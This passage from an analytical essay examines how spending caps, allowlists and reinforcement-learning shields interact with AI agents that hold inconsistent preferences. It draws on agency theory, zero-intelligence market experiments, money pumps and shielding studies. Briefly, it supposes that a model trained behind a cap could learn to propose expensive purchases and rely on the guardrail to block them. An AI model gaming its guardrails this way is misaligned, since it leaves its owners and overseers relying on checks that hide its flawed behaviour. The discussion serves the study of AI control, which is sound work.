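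These arguments show that an observer has choices to make, but not that every choice is equally good. Abel and colleagues leave open how to select a frame. Their case is philosophical, and they neither define a frame formally nor give a proof.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this view makes agency depend on perspective, so it could not be an objective feature of a system. They propose classifying systems by how they process information. Class I systems react without memory. Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules. Class III systems change their own rules as a result of their activity. Only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them necessarily are.

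By these descriptions, an allowlist belongs in Class I and a running budget in Class II, so neither is an agent by itself. But Kagan and colleagues also classify a system by the most complex processing it contains, so a budget plus an employee who revises it after every bad month would be in Class III. Someone still has to decide whether the employee is part of the system before the measurement can begin.

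### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test that researchers can apply to each component. It defines an agent as a system that would change how it chooses if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent, even though it stops the water.

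The main example is a mouse on an icy row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but slips the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. Going right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left 30%. If somebody usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse can learn this, it will start going left. The experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to how slippery the ice was, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

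To apply the test to a guardrail, suppose a thief takes over an approved supplier's account, so that permitted payments now go to the thief.

- **Fixed code** goes on permitting the payments, because the supplier is still on the list. It fails the test in the same way as a thermostat, which would go on switching a heater on if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room.
- **A human approver** who learns of the theft would start refusing, and so passes. An approver who sees only the amounts has no chance to adapt, and one who approves everything unread behaves like the code.
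- **An operator who rewrites the rules** would take the supplier off the list. The operator passes, and so does the system made up of the operator and the code. Kenton and colleagues say the same of a thermostat together with its designers, who would have built it differently if they had known what the heater would do.

This helps with the allowlist that defeated the seller by omitting C. If nobody had cyclic trades in mind, the list stopped the pump the way the rock stops the water. If the owner left C off to prevent the pump, the list and its owner together are trying to prevent losses.

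Kenton and colleagues say that most systems trained by reinforcement learning would pursue a different policy only if somebody retrained them. They therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy. By this standard, a frozen model next to a fixed cap might contain no agent, while the company that trains the model and the owner who sets the cap would both be agents. Models that read text complicate this, because one that reads about the theft in its messages may stop proposing the payments. Whether this counts as a new policy or the same policy with a new input depends on the choice of frame, as Abel and colleagues describe.

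Kenton and colleagues turn the test into an algorithm that uses the results of such experiments to draw a diagram of the agents involved. They prove that the diagram is correct under several assumptions, including that every agent maximises expected utility. A model with cyclic preferences violates that assumption, so the proof cannot be used to determine whether the trading agent is one agent or part of a larger one, although the informal test still applies.

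The algorithm also has trouble with agents that share a goal. In one example, it wrongly assigns all of a human's and a robot's decisions to one agent. It would presumably also treat an approver and a model with identical goals as one agent, but it should identify the manager and the model that disagreed about internet contracts as two. In another example, a person can override an agent's actions, and Kenton and colleagues represent the override as a chance event in the agent's environment. The agent's best policy depends on how the overrides work, which matters if it learns while they are in force. A person with power over a machine can therefore be an agent in one diagram and part of the environment in another, and Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on the variables a researcher includes.

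Some diagrams are still wrong. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning system with an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which predicts how much reward they will bring. One accurate diagram shows two agents with different goals, and a coarser one shows a single agent seeking reward. A third diagram treats only the critic as an agent, which leads to the false conclusion that the system isn't trying to influence its reward. Similarly, an analyst can treat a model and its approver as one agent or two, but drawing the approver as a fixed rule would hide any goals the approver has.

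### Groups and notebooks

Philosophers have debated similar boundaries for people. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organisations are agents in their own right, because they form judgements and goals that nobody can simply infer from their members' views. Suppose three managers will buy from a supplier only if it is both reliable and cheap. The first thinks it is both, the second thinks it is only reliable, and the third thinks it is only cheap. One majority thinks the supplier is reliable and another thinks it is cheap, yet a majority opposes buying. To act consistently, the group needs some procedure for overruling one of these majorities.

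A model with a fixed cap has no such procedure, since nothing in it detects or resolves conflicts between what the model proposes and what the cap permits. A model and a manager who have agreed how to settle their disagreements, as in the contract Wentworth and Lorell propose, are a much better candidate for being a group agent.

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes addresses in a notebook that he always carries and trusts without question. They argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for other people. By that standard, a record of the remaining budget that the model consults before every proposal could be part of the model's reasoning. A guardrail that blocks a proposal after the model has made it is more like an external obstacle.

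### A boundary for each purpose

If several boundaries are defensible, the best choice depends on the question being asked. A seller who wants to predict the next trade should treat the model and the guardrail as one system. That system will buy with $20 of the cap left, but with nothing left it won't, whatever the model proposes. Economists have disagreed over how much a budget limit explains the orderly market that can emerge when traders bid at random, but a forecaster can get the prices right without settling that. Treating the two as one system is no longer enough when somebody changes the rule, because predicting the effect of a higher cap requires knowing what the model would propose with the extra money.

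To assign blame, it helps to consider each part separately and ask who would have acted differently with better information. Suppose a $100 monthly cap has let a seller take $1,200 in a year. The cap can be ruled out, because no information would have changed what it did. That leaves the developer who trained a model that buys in circles, the owner who chose a monthly limit and never looked at the purchases, and the seller. These are only candidates, since blame also depends on what each of them ought to have known. An outsider with a claim against the company may reasonably treat the company as a single party, and List and Pettit argue that an organisation can be responsible in addition to its members.

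To predict what happens if the company redeploys the model, we need to draw the boundary around the model and whatever moves with it, such as its instructions. Kagan and colleagues observe that a brain doesn't lose its capacity for agency when the body cannot carry out its intentions. Similarly, a disposition to trade in circles can survive a spending cap. Without the cap, the trading agent would lose $60 a circuit. There is little sign of this in its record under the cap, which shows one purchase of C for $20 that any buyer who preferred C to A might have made. The blocked request for B doesn't reveal the cycle either, since a model that consistently ranked B above C and C above A would have made the same two proposals. The difference would appear only when somebody offered the agent A in exchange for B, and under the cap it never holds B.

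## What economics found about constraints that stand in for rationality

A spending cap can make the trading agent's record look orderly even though its preferences are still circular. Economists have argued since the 1960s about a similar effect in markets, where limits on what people can do sometimes produce the behaviour that theorists had attributed to rational choice.

### Buyers who choose at random

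In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), the economist Gary Becker asked whether buyers have to be rational for demand to fall when a price rises. He imagined buyers who spend all their money but divide it between two goods at random.

Suppose each buyer has $60 to spend on tea at $1 a cup and coffee at $2 a cup. Each picks the share of the money that goes on tea, and every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so the average share is one half. Peck (2006) gives the general formula:

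average quantity bought = average share × income ÷ price

At $1 a cup, the buyers average 0.5 × 60 ÷ 1 = 30 cups of tea. If the price doubles to $2, they average 15 because the same money buys less tea, even though none of them has decided to economise.

A single buyer can still buy more tea after the price rises. Someone who spent 20% of their budget on tea before the price doubled and 90% afterward would go from 12 cups to 27. If every buyer picks a new share after the price doubles, a quarter of them will buy more tea than before. Becker's result is therefore about averages, and it becomes more reliable as the number of buyers grows.

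Peck shows that the shares don't have to be equally likely. As long as the average share lies strictly between zero and one, average purchases match those of a single person who maximises utility. In this example, an observer who saw only the averages could explain them with a utility equal to the square root of the product of the tea and coffee quantities, although no buyer has that preference.

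The result holds only if the average share stays the same when the price changes. If the higher price led everyone to spend all their money on tea, they would still average 30 cups. The buyers' errors must also be largely independent. A thousand shopping agents running on the same model might all pick the same odd share, which would make their total as erratic as one buyer's.

Langlois (2009) recounts in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* that the economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had not eliminated rationality, because Becker assumed that buyers take prices as given. Becker's summary was that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". Sundstrom (2014) warns against reading too much into this, since a market can have a downward-sloping demand curve and still be inefficient, as in the example, where a buyer who hates tea may buy 30 cups of it.

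### Random traders in an auction

Three decades later, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder measured efficiency. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder recalls that the work grew out of a course on program trading he designed after the stock market crash of 1987. His students wrote trading programs and wanted to compete against one of his. He and Gode wrote a one-line strategy that named prices at random, and it did so well that they spent months looking for bugs.

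*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) reports an experiment that used a continuous double auction, the kind of market found on many stock exchanges. Buyers can post bids and sellers can post asking prices at any time, and a trade happens when a bid meets an ask. Each buyer had a private value for each unit and earned that value minus the price, while each seller had a private cost and earned the price minus that cost.

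Each market had twelve traders, six buyers and six sellers. The traders were graduate business students in some markets and computer programs in others. The students had four minutes to trade, and the programs had 30 seconds. Duffy (2006) describes two kinds of program in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*. The unconstrained programs picked prices at random between 0 and 200, regardless of profit. The constrained programs also picked at random, but a buyer could not bid more than its value and a seller could not ask less than its cost.

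Gode and Sunder ran the comparison with five different sets of values and costs. They measured efficiency as the gains that traders actually made, taken together, as a share of the gains that were possible. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, gives these figures:

| Traders | How they chose prices | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Business students | By their own strategies | Close to 99% |
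| Constrained programs | At random, but never at a loss | Close to 99% |
| Unconstrained programs | At random | No more than 90% |

A rule against trading at a loss was enough to bring random programs up to the students' level. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure and does not depend on traders' motivation, intelligence or learning.

Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, imagines buyers who value five units at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and sellers with costs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 for their five units. Total gains are largest, at 9 + 5 + 1 = 15, when the top three buyers trade with the three lowest-cost sellers. Without a no-loss rule, the buyer who values a unit at 2 might buy from the seller whose cost is 9, and together they would lose 7 whatever the price.

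The no-loss rule prevents that trade but doesn't guarantee a good result. If the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on down the list, nobody loses, yet the total gain is only 5, or 33% of what was possible. The auction makes this pairing unlikely because the highest bid and the lowest ask take priority. A buyer who bids at random between 0 and 10 will usually outbid one limited to bids between 0 and 2, so the traders with the most to gain tend to trade first.

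The auction can still be inefficient when many buyers with low values and sellers with high costs crowd out better trades. Sunder describes a simple model in which an unlimited number of such traders reduces expected efficiency to about 80%.

High efficiency also doesn't mean that each trader did well. If the buyer at 10 pays the seller at 1 a price of 9.50, the total gain is still 9, but the buyer receives only 0.50 of it. At a price of 5.50, the buyer would have gained 4.50. An owner who sends an agent to such a market cares about the agent's share, which the efficiency figure doesn't measure. Ladley notes that traders' profits deviated more from their theoretical levels with unconstrained programs than with constrained programs or people. Among people, the deviations also tended to shrink a little from one trading day to the next, which didn't happen with the programs.

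### Whether the no-loss rule belongs to the market or the trader

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, dispute both what the constrained programs achieved and what made them achieve it.

Gode and Sunder claimed that prices converged to the level where supply meets demand. Gjerstad and Shachat ran the constrained programs for 150 trading periods and found that prices kept swinging widely. The median standard deviation of prices within a period was 8.53, compared with 1.70 in markets with human traders. Programs with a simple learning rule, which estimated from past bids and trades how likely an offer was to succeed, had a median of 1.74.

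Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "converge". In Tubaro's small market, the first trade could take place at any price from 1 to 10. Once the two buyers willing to pay the most have traded with the two sellers willing to accept the least, the only trade left that avoids a loss is between a buyer who will pay up to 6 and a seller who will accept as little as 5. The final price must then fall between 5 and 6, where supply meets demand, even though nobody has learned anything. On the next trading day, the first price can again be anything from 1 to 10. Gjerstad and Shachat ask whether anyone would say that a wheat price had converged if buyers paid $624, $371 and $736 in turn and only the day's last trade, at $514, was near the predicted price.

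Cliff and Bruten show in *Zero is Not Enough* that even the average price among random traders can differ significantly from the predicted price when supply and demand are asymmetric. The evidence for efficiency is therefore much stronger than the evidence for stable prices.

The other objection is that the no-loss rule is not a real budget constraint, although Gode and Sunder called it one and treated it as discipline that the market imposes. A market has reason to stop people from bidding money they don't have. But a buyer who values a unit at $90 may have $200 in the bank, and a real budget constraint would let that buyer bid $150. To stop the bid, the market's organisers would have to know what the unit was worth to the buyer. Gjerstad and Shachat point out that the organisers would need to interrogate buyers about their values, search them for extra money and confiscate whatever they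 found.

The rule differs even more from a budget constraint when a buyer wants several units. Suppose the first unit is worth $100 to the buyer and the second $60, and the budget is $160. The buyer could bid $150 for the first unit without breaking the budget. The simulations stay efficient only if the rule limits the bid on each unit to that unit's value. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the rule is really individual rationality, meaning that traders attempt only trades that leave them at least as well off. On their reading, Gode and Sunder put this rationality into the programs and then credited the market with the results.

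Tubaro agrees that the rule isn't a budget constraint. She contrasts it with an auction experiment by Kagel, Harstad and Levin (1987), in which participants were allowed to bid more than the item was worth to them. They received a starting balance and could keep making losses until it ran out. That limit is a real budget constraint, and it resembles a total spending cap much more closely than Gode and Sunder's rule does.

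But Tubaro thinks the programs were less rational than Gjerstad and Shachat's analysis suggests. An earlier version of their paper represented the traders' supply and demand as the choices of people who maximise utility. Tubaro instead compares the programs with the buyers described by the nineteenth-century engineer Jules Dupuit, who never pay more than a thing is worth to them but don't look for the best deal either, so their trades improve their position without maximising anything.

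She also finds some rationality in the rule that buyers had to trade their most valuable unit first and sellers their cheapest, which the auction itself doesn't require. Dupuit's example was a household that buys water for personal needs before it buys any for the garden or the fountain. Doing the reverse would be a mistake, and the experiment's rule prevented mistakes of that kind.

In his later account, Sunder partly concedes the critics' point. He now describes the no-loss conditions as weak forms of individual rationality and says that he and Gode assumed that traders "have the judgment to avoid losses". But he adds that these conditions are "almost indistinguishable" from the limits that markets impose. That is true for a buyer whose money equals the value of the unit. For the buyer with $200 in the bank, however, the no-loss condition rules out bids between $90 and $200 that the market's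 limit would allow.

### The same dispute about models and guardrails

The argument over random traders is also about where a system's good behaviour comes from, and the same question applies to any AI agent that spends money within limits. Suppose a program bids at random between $0 and $200 for a unit worth $100 to its owner, and an external guardrail blocks every bid above $100. The guardrail blocks about half of the bids, and the rest are spread evenly between $0 and $100. Other traders therefore see the same distribution of bids as they would if the program followed the no-loss rule itself.

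Gjerstad and Shachat attribute the no-loss rule to the trader because no market could have access to what each unit is worth to each buyer. This argument doesn't apply to AI agents, because an owner often knows roughly what a purchase is worth. Tubaro observes that Gode and Sunder, who assigned the values themselves, acted as a "centralized, perfectly informed authority". An owner who writes a mandate can play a similar role, though with less complete information, so the no-loss rule can be placed outside both the market and the model.

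Whether a spending limit works as a no-loss rule or only as a budget depends on how the owner writes it. A mandate to buy a particular pair of trainers for at most $200 works as a no-loss rule if the trainers are worth $200 to the user. A card with a $200 limit and no restriction on what it buys is only a budget, because the model could spend $150 on something worth $20. The simulations support the no-loss rule. They provide no evidence that a cap on total spending would have the same effect, and Gjerstad and Shachat's example of a buyer who wants several units suggests that it wouldn't.

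The simulations also did not expose anyone to a money pump. The programs were erratic, but each unit had one fixed value or cost and nobody could resell it in the same trading period, so a trader could not go through a cycle of trades. Random bids can also be too high or too low, whereas a cyclic preference produces the same mistake each time a seller makes the right offer. A no-loss rule would stop the cycle if it used the owner's fixed values, for the same reason that an owner's ranking did in the earlier examples, but not if it used the model's own pairwise preferences, because every swap would then count as a gain.

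### When sellers compete

Competition can stop a money pump without restricting the buyer. *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) gives the example of someone who believes that eating an apple will save their life, and so values one at $10 million. The mistake costs them nothing, because shops sell apples to everyone at the same price. But if the person believes that only one farm's apples will work, and the farmer knows it, the farmer can charge them a very high price.

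Laibson's main example concerns preferences that change over time. A consumer has 3 units of a good to consume on day 1, 2 units on day 2 and 1 unit on day 3, or (3, 2, 1) for short. Each day the consumer gives full weight to the present and half weight to every later day. With c₁, c₂ and c₃ for the amounts consumed, the consumer ranks plans as follows:

- On day 1, by ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃).
- On day 2, by ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃.

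Because of the logarithm, ln, each extra unit on a given day adds less than the one before. On day 1 the consumer gives days 2 and 3 equal weight, but when day 2 arrives they give it twice as much weight as day 3. The consumer is naive, meaning they don't foresee this change.

| | One seller | Competing sellers |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) |
| After the first trade | (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) | (3, 1.5, 1.5) |
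| After the second trade | (2.91, 1.84, 0.92) | (3, 2, 1) |

A single seller who can make take-it-or-leave-it offers first offers to even out the consumer's consumption on days 2 and 3. The day 1 formula values the new plan exactly as highly as the old one, at about 1.445, although the new plan contains less consumption in total. On day 2 the consumer wants to consume more immediately, so the seller provides more for that day in exchange for some of day 3's consumption, again at a profit. The consumer ends up with less on every day than at the start, and the seller has kept about a third of a unit.

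With several sellers, any seller who tried to keep part of the consumer's goods would lose the business to a rival with a better offer. In the competitive version, the consumer swaps half a unit of consumption on day 2 for half a unit on day 3 and then swaps it back, so the consumer's plans still cycle but the consumer loses nothing.

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in a competitive equilibrium, no consumer takes part in a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with. The result holds for any beliefs consumers have about their own future behaviour, however mistaken, but it requires their preferences to be time-separable. This roughly means that the value of consuming something on one day doesn't depend on what they consume on other days.

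The exception is when trades carry a cost. In an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that agents can then still lose in this way, but only if they misjudge their own future behaviour. In the example, a small fee on each trade would leave the naive consumer with (3, 2, 1) minus two fees. A consumer who foresaw the change of mind would not trade, and Laibson shows that such a consumer is safe even from the single seller.

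The theorem doesn't cover the trading agent, because no formula like the consumer's fits its cyclic preferences. The agent still has some protection if it can trade at market prices. Suppose A costs $100, B $110 and C $120. The agent pays $20 to move from A to C, gets $10 back when it moves to B, and gets another $10 when it returns to A. As long as each item has one price, the payments over any cycle add up to zero. But with a fee of $1 a trade, the agent loses $3 every cycle, and nothing in the market limits the number of cycles.

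An allowlist can take this protection away. A mandate that names a single merchant may keep out fraudsters, but then the agent, like the person who believes in only one farm's apples, can't turn to a rival, so the owner depends on the price limit.

Competition also protects buyers only on the costs they compare. Laibson cites a printer that sold for $29.99 but would have needed about $2,400 of supplies over four years of ordinary use. He also reports on 80 eBay auctions run by Hossain and Morgan, in which buyers paid $7.54 when shipping was free and $10.14, including shipping, when the seller charged $3.99 for it. An agent that ranks offers by advertised price could overpay in the same way, even when many sellers compete.

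Finally, a competitive market can leave someone worse off without anyone exploiting them. Suppose the consumer starts with (2.5, 2, 1.5) and does foresee the change of mind. If the day 1 self did nothing, the day 2 self would trade away more day 3 consumption than the day 1 self wants. The day 1 self therefore consumes more on day 1, and the result is (3, 2, 1). The total is still 6 units, so no seller has gained, but on each of the three days the consumer ranks this plan below the original.

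As Laibson notes, a binding commitment made on day 1 could prevent this, provided nobody else could undo it. A guardrail that blocked the day 2 trade would be such a commitment. It would help the consumer where competition had failed, but a rigid commitment is risky if circumstances change.

### Explaining the situation instead of the mind

Debra Satz and John Ferejohn argued more broadly in *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994) that rational-choice explanations are most credible under scarcity, "where human choice is severely constrained", according to Protevi's *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn* (2016).

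One of their examples is the firm. Economists can often predict that a firm in a competitive market will act to maximise profit, even if its managers care about prestige or follow habit. The pattern stays much the same when new managers take over, because they face similar competitive pressure. Similarly, political parties are easier to predict than individual voters, and peasants on the edge of starvation tend to avoid risk whatever their temperaments.

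Satz and Ferejohn argue that an explanation can treat people as if they were maximising something without describing any calculation in their heads. They don't deny that people have beliefs and desires, or that these sometimes explain what people do. But it would be a mistake to treat a theory that works in tightly constrained situations as an account of human psychology. Someone could make the same mistake about an AI agent that has only ever acted under strict spending rules.

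Gode and Sunder's experiment tested whether people or constraints matter more by replacing the human traders and keeping the constraints. The no-loss rule and the auction could account for the market's efficiency, but stable prices required traders who learned.

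## Whether losses change the model or the guardrail

Gode and Sunder made a market efficient by adding a rule, while the programs trading in it still picked prices at random. According to the coherence argument for AI, losses lead instead to a more consistent model. A company whose AI agent is losing money can often choose between adding a rule to the guardrail and making the model more consistent.

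Grace presents coherence arguments as describing a force that makes consistent behaviour more likely without guaranteeing it. An inconsistent system gives somebody a reason to change it, but somebody has to act on that reason, because the arguments will not, she writes, "fly in from the platonic realm and reshape irrational creatures". She also notes that the strength of this incentive depends on how hard the system is to change, and therefore on the means available for changing it.

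Grace illustrates hidden inconsistency with two parked cars. The couple in one car enjoy sitting there. In the other, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will let the car go where the other wants. The cars look the same from outside, but Grace expects the second couple to settle their conflict eventually and drive off, because it is keeping them from their outing. A model under a spending cap can also have conflicting preferences that its record doesn't show. But if the cap has prevented most of the losses from that conflict, nobody has much reason to resolve it.

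### Who loses the money

When the trading agent pays for a full circuit of swaps, its owner loses $60, since the model has no money of its own. The loss may appear in the model's input for its next proposal, but the model's trained dispositions stay the same unless somebody retrains it.

Grace lists three routes: reform by the agent, reform by its makers or a selection process, and competition. She concentrates on the first and expects the other two to work similarly, though she says she hasn't thought them through. The difference between the routes matters for guardrails because an agent that reformed itself would have to change its preferences, whereas its owner can use a guardrail to stop losing money without changing the agent's preferences.

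Grace discusses owners and makers mainly in footnotes. In the gym membership example, she says that makers and users who prefer having money and can alter the assistant have much the same incentive as the assistant to stop it wasting money. Another footnote describes an owner who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and an AI that then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI could be consistent, since it may value red balls more on Tuesdays. But the owner and the AI together could have done better, and Grace thinks this gives the makers a reason to reform the AI.

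A rule that blocked any red ball above $13 would also prevent the purchase, without changing how the AI values Tuesday's balls. Grace's footnote therefore supports a prediction about the AI and its guardrail together. Somebody will want to stop the owner and the AI from working against each other, but may not care whether the change happens in the model or outside it.

### What it costs to leave the model alone

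Suppose a seller takes the uncapped trading agent around the cycle 1,000 times a year, costing the operator $60,000, and retraining the model to remove the cycle would cost $10,000. (These figures are invented, like the earlier ones.) If retraining were the only remedy, the operator would pay for it and be $50,000 better off within a year.

But the operator can also set a $100 monthly cap, which costs almost nothing and cuts the loss to $1,200 a year. Retraining could then save at most another $1,200 a year, so it would take more than eight years to repay its cost. The operator therefore adds the cap and leaves the model alone. The losses led to a change that reduced them, as the coherence argument predicts, but the change was to the guardrail.

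Now suppose the cap also blocks purchases that would be worth $15,000 a year more to the operator than their price. Keeping the cap then costs $16,200 a year, made up of $1,200 in losses and $15,000 in missed gains. If retraining the model made the cap unnecessary, it would pay for itself in less than eight months.

The general condition is:

pressure on the model = losses that still get through + gains the guardrail prevents

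Both amounts are per year, so retraining pays if their sum, multiplied by the number of years the operator will use the retrained model, is greater than the cost of retraining. A guardrail that blocks every purchase eliminates the losses but also prevents every gain, so the operator can still have a strong reason to change the model. A guardrail that distinguishes good trades from bad ones reduces both amounts, which weakens that reason.

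The condition assumes that the operator would remove the guardrail after retraining, which may be wrong if the guardrail has another purpose. A company worried about prompt injection, for example, would keep a cap on even a perfectly consistent model to limit the damage. Some good purchases would get through because the money pump would no longer use up the allowance, but the cap would still block spending above $100 a month. Retraining would then recover only part of the $15,000.

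The condition also compares retraining only with the existing guardrail, when the operator might be able to buy a better one. Suppose a $500 monthly cap would let $6,000 of losses through and block purchases worth only $2,000. Alternatively, a person could check every purchase for $4,000 a year, stop the pump and approve everything worth buying. If the retrained model needs no rule, the total costs are:

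| Remedy | Cost over one year | Cost over three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | $180,000 |
| $100 monthly cap | $16,200 | $48,600 |
| $500 monthly cap | $8,000 | $24,000 |
| Approval of every purchase | $4,000 | $12,000 |
| Retraining | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The operator should hire the approver if it is planning for less than two and a half years, and retrain the model if longer. So the amount it is willing to pay for retraining depends on the price of the best available guardrail as well as on how badly the present one performs.

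The time period matters because the operator might replace the model before retraining has paid for itself. If the operator switched to a new model every year and each one needed the same correction, retraining would cost $30,000 over three years. The approver would still cost $12,000, because the same person can check the new model's purchases. Rapid progress in AI could therefore favour changing the guardrail, unless newer models are consistent enough not to need correcting.

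Many companies use a model that another company developed, so they bear the losses but may be unable to retrain it. They can still rewrite its instructions, change the spending rules or switch to a different model. Suppose 100 customers use the same model, and each loses $1,200 a year under a monthly cap. Together they lose $120,000 a year, far more than the $10,000 that retraining would cost. But no single customer would spend $10,000 to save $1,200 a year, and the developer doesn't bear the losses. The developer has a reason to retrain only if a more consistent model would win or keep customers, and the caps weaken that reason by keeping each customer's loss small.

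Competition between the customers needn't produce consistent models either. A firm with a consistent model and no cap has an advantage over a firm with a cyclic model and a cap, but only by the sum of the second firm's losses and missed gains. If that is $1,200 a year, slightly lower office rent would outweigh it. Firms that let their agents lose $60,000 are in more danger, so competition would mostly remove inconsistent models that have no effective guardrail.

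### Learning behind a shield

In this account, the operator deliberately chooses what to change. During training, an algorithm changes the model automatically in response to rewards and penalties. Coherence pressure might work more reliably during training, but a guardrail that is active at that stage can also keep losses from reaching the algorithm. Research on shields, which are guardrails used in reinforcement learning, provides some evidence of what happens when it does.

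The basic design comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017). Its running example is a controller for a 100-litre water tank. The inflow valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds, so opening it can add 6 litres if nobody is drawing water. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Otherwise it interferes as little as possible, and the learner is free to look for the setting that uses the least energy.

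If a shield replaces an unsafe choice after the learner has made it, it is unclear what the learner should conclude about the action it proposed. Suppose a travel agent in training proposes a $150 hotel, the guardrail books a $90 hotel instead, and the trip goes well. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to update the learner:

- **Punish the proposal.** The learner gets a penalty for proposing the $150 hotel. This discourages such proposals, but there is no guarantee that they will disappear from the final policy.
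- **Credit the proposal.** The learner gets the reward that the $90 hotel earned, as if its own proposal had earned it. It may then go on proposing expensive hotels, because the guardrail always turns them into good bookings.

Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training under either method. Crediting the reward to the action the model proposed is harmless while the shield is on, because the model doesn't need to learn to avoid unsafe actions. It becomes a problem if someone later removes the shield and expects the model to have learned to avoid them.

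They also suggest letting the learner submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield executes the first safe one. This would help the purchasing agent whose favourite supplier, X, was not on its company's approved list. The agent would list a second choice after X, and the guardrail would order from that supplier instead of ordering nothing. The guardrail would then prevent fewer gains, reducing the pressure on the model. A model with cyclic preferences among the suppliers has no ranking to submit, so it would still need another way to choose.

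*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested what agents trained with a shield had learned, using a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A snake wins by eating all its apples before its opponent does or by cutting the opponent off. At each crossing, the shield calculated the risk of a collision over the next few steps for every available corridor. The strict version blocked a corridor if the risk was above 1% even if the snake played as safely as possible afterwards. The lenient version allowed a risk of up to 50%.

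Some of the shields only blocked corridors. Könighofer and colleagues called the others "informed" shields, because they also gave the learner a penalty of 100 points for each blocked action, as large as the penalty for losing a game. After training, each snake played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict shield. These are the results for a snake whose rewards encouraged risky play:

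| Training | Wins with shield off | Wins with shield on |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, how the snakes had trained made little difference. Their win totals were within 19 of one another, about the variation chance would produce over 1,000 games. With the shield off, the snake trained behind a strict shield won 172 fewer games than the one trained without protection, and its average reward was half as large. The snakes trained with a shield also crashed more often when they played without it. The gap in wins is too large to be luck in the games themselves, although retraining the snakes might change its size.

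The shielded snakes had collected higher rewards during training, so anyone using those rewards to choose a snake to play without a shield would have chosen the wrong one. Könighofer and colleagues explain that a learner that never experiences the result of an unsafe action may treat that action as a safe alternative. In terms of the cost account, the shield reduced the losses that got through, so there was less pressure on the policy to change.

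Penalties for blocked actions partly restored the pressure to learn to avoid danger. With the strict shield, they raised unshielded wins from 698 to 776, still 94 fewer than for the snake that had trained without a shield. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the timing of the penalty could explain the gap. An unshielded snake gets its penalty when it crashes, but an informed shield penalises the turn that might lead to a crash several steps later, so the connection with the danger is harder to learn.

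All three snakes that trained behind shields also concentrated on cutting off their opponent instead of collecting apples at a safe distance. That can be a good strategy when something else prevents collisions. Similarly, if training never penalised a purchasing model for blocked orders, it could learn to propose every expensive item and rely on the cap to block those over the limit.

The experiments with a more cautious snake show that a shield can also cause losses by being too strict. During training, the strict shield sometimes kept the snake away from apples because of a slight risk, which gave the opponent time to finish first. The lenient informed shield led to slightly higher rewards. The missed apples are like the $15,000 in blocked purchases, and a designer could respond by loosening the shield instead of improving the snake.

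In an earlier test with a much simpler learning program, Könighofer and colleagues kept the shield in place after training. The snake trained with the shield won 96 of 100 games, while the one trained without it won 54. A policy can therefore be well suited to its guardrail and do badly without it.

These experiments didn't involve money pumps, and a crash is a bad outcome but doesn't show inconsistent preferences. The shield also had an accurate model of the game, and the networks were small and far simpler than the models in today's AI agents. The experiments are useful here because Könighofer and colleagues removed the shield and measured the policy that remained, a test that an operator with a well-behaved capped agent may never run.

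### Shielding in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has made shields easier to use and change. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software that adds shields to standard training programs. It compares learners with and without shields in two small grid worlds, averaging each result over five training runs.

In one world, the agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 1 point for slipping into lava, with a 10% chance of slipping sideways on certain tiles. The unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training, while shielded agents rarely fell in. In the other world, the agent has to avoid a patrolling opponent. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, but the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent effectively, even though it lost a point every time it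 was caught.

These results complicate the idea that removing a guardrail would let losses correct the model. The unshielded agents suffered the losses directly and still didn't learn to prevent them, at least in the training they had. Pranger and Könighofer think the shield helps by letting the agent concentrate on its task instead of learning by trial and error to avoid the opponent. They did not test the shielded agents with the shield off, so we can't tell from their experiments whether those agents learned at all to avoid the opponent on their own.

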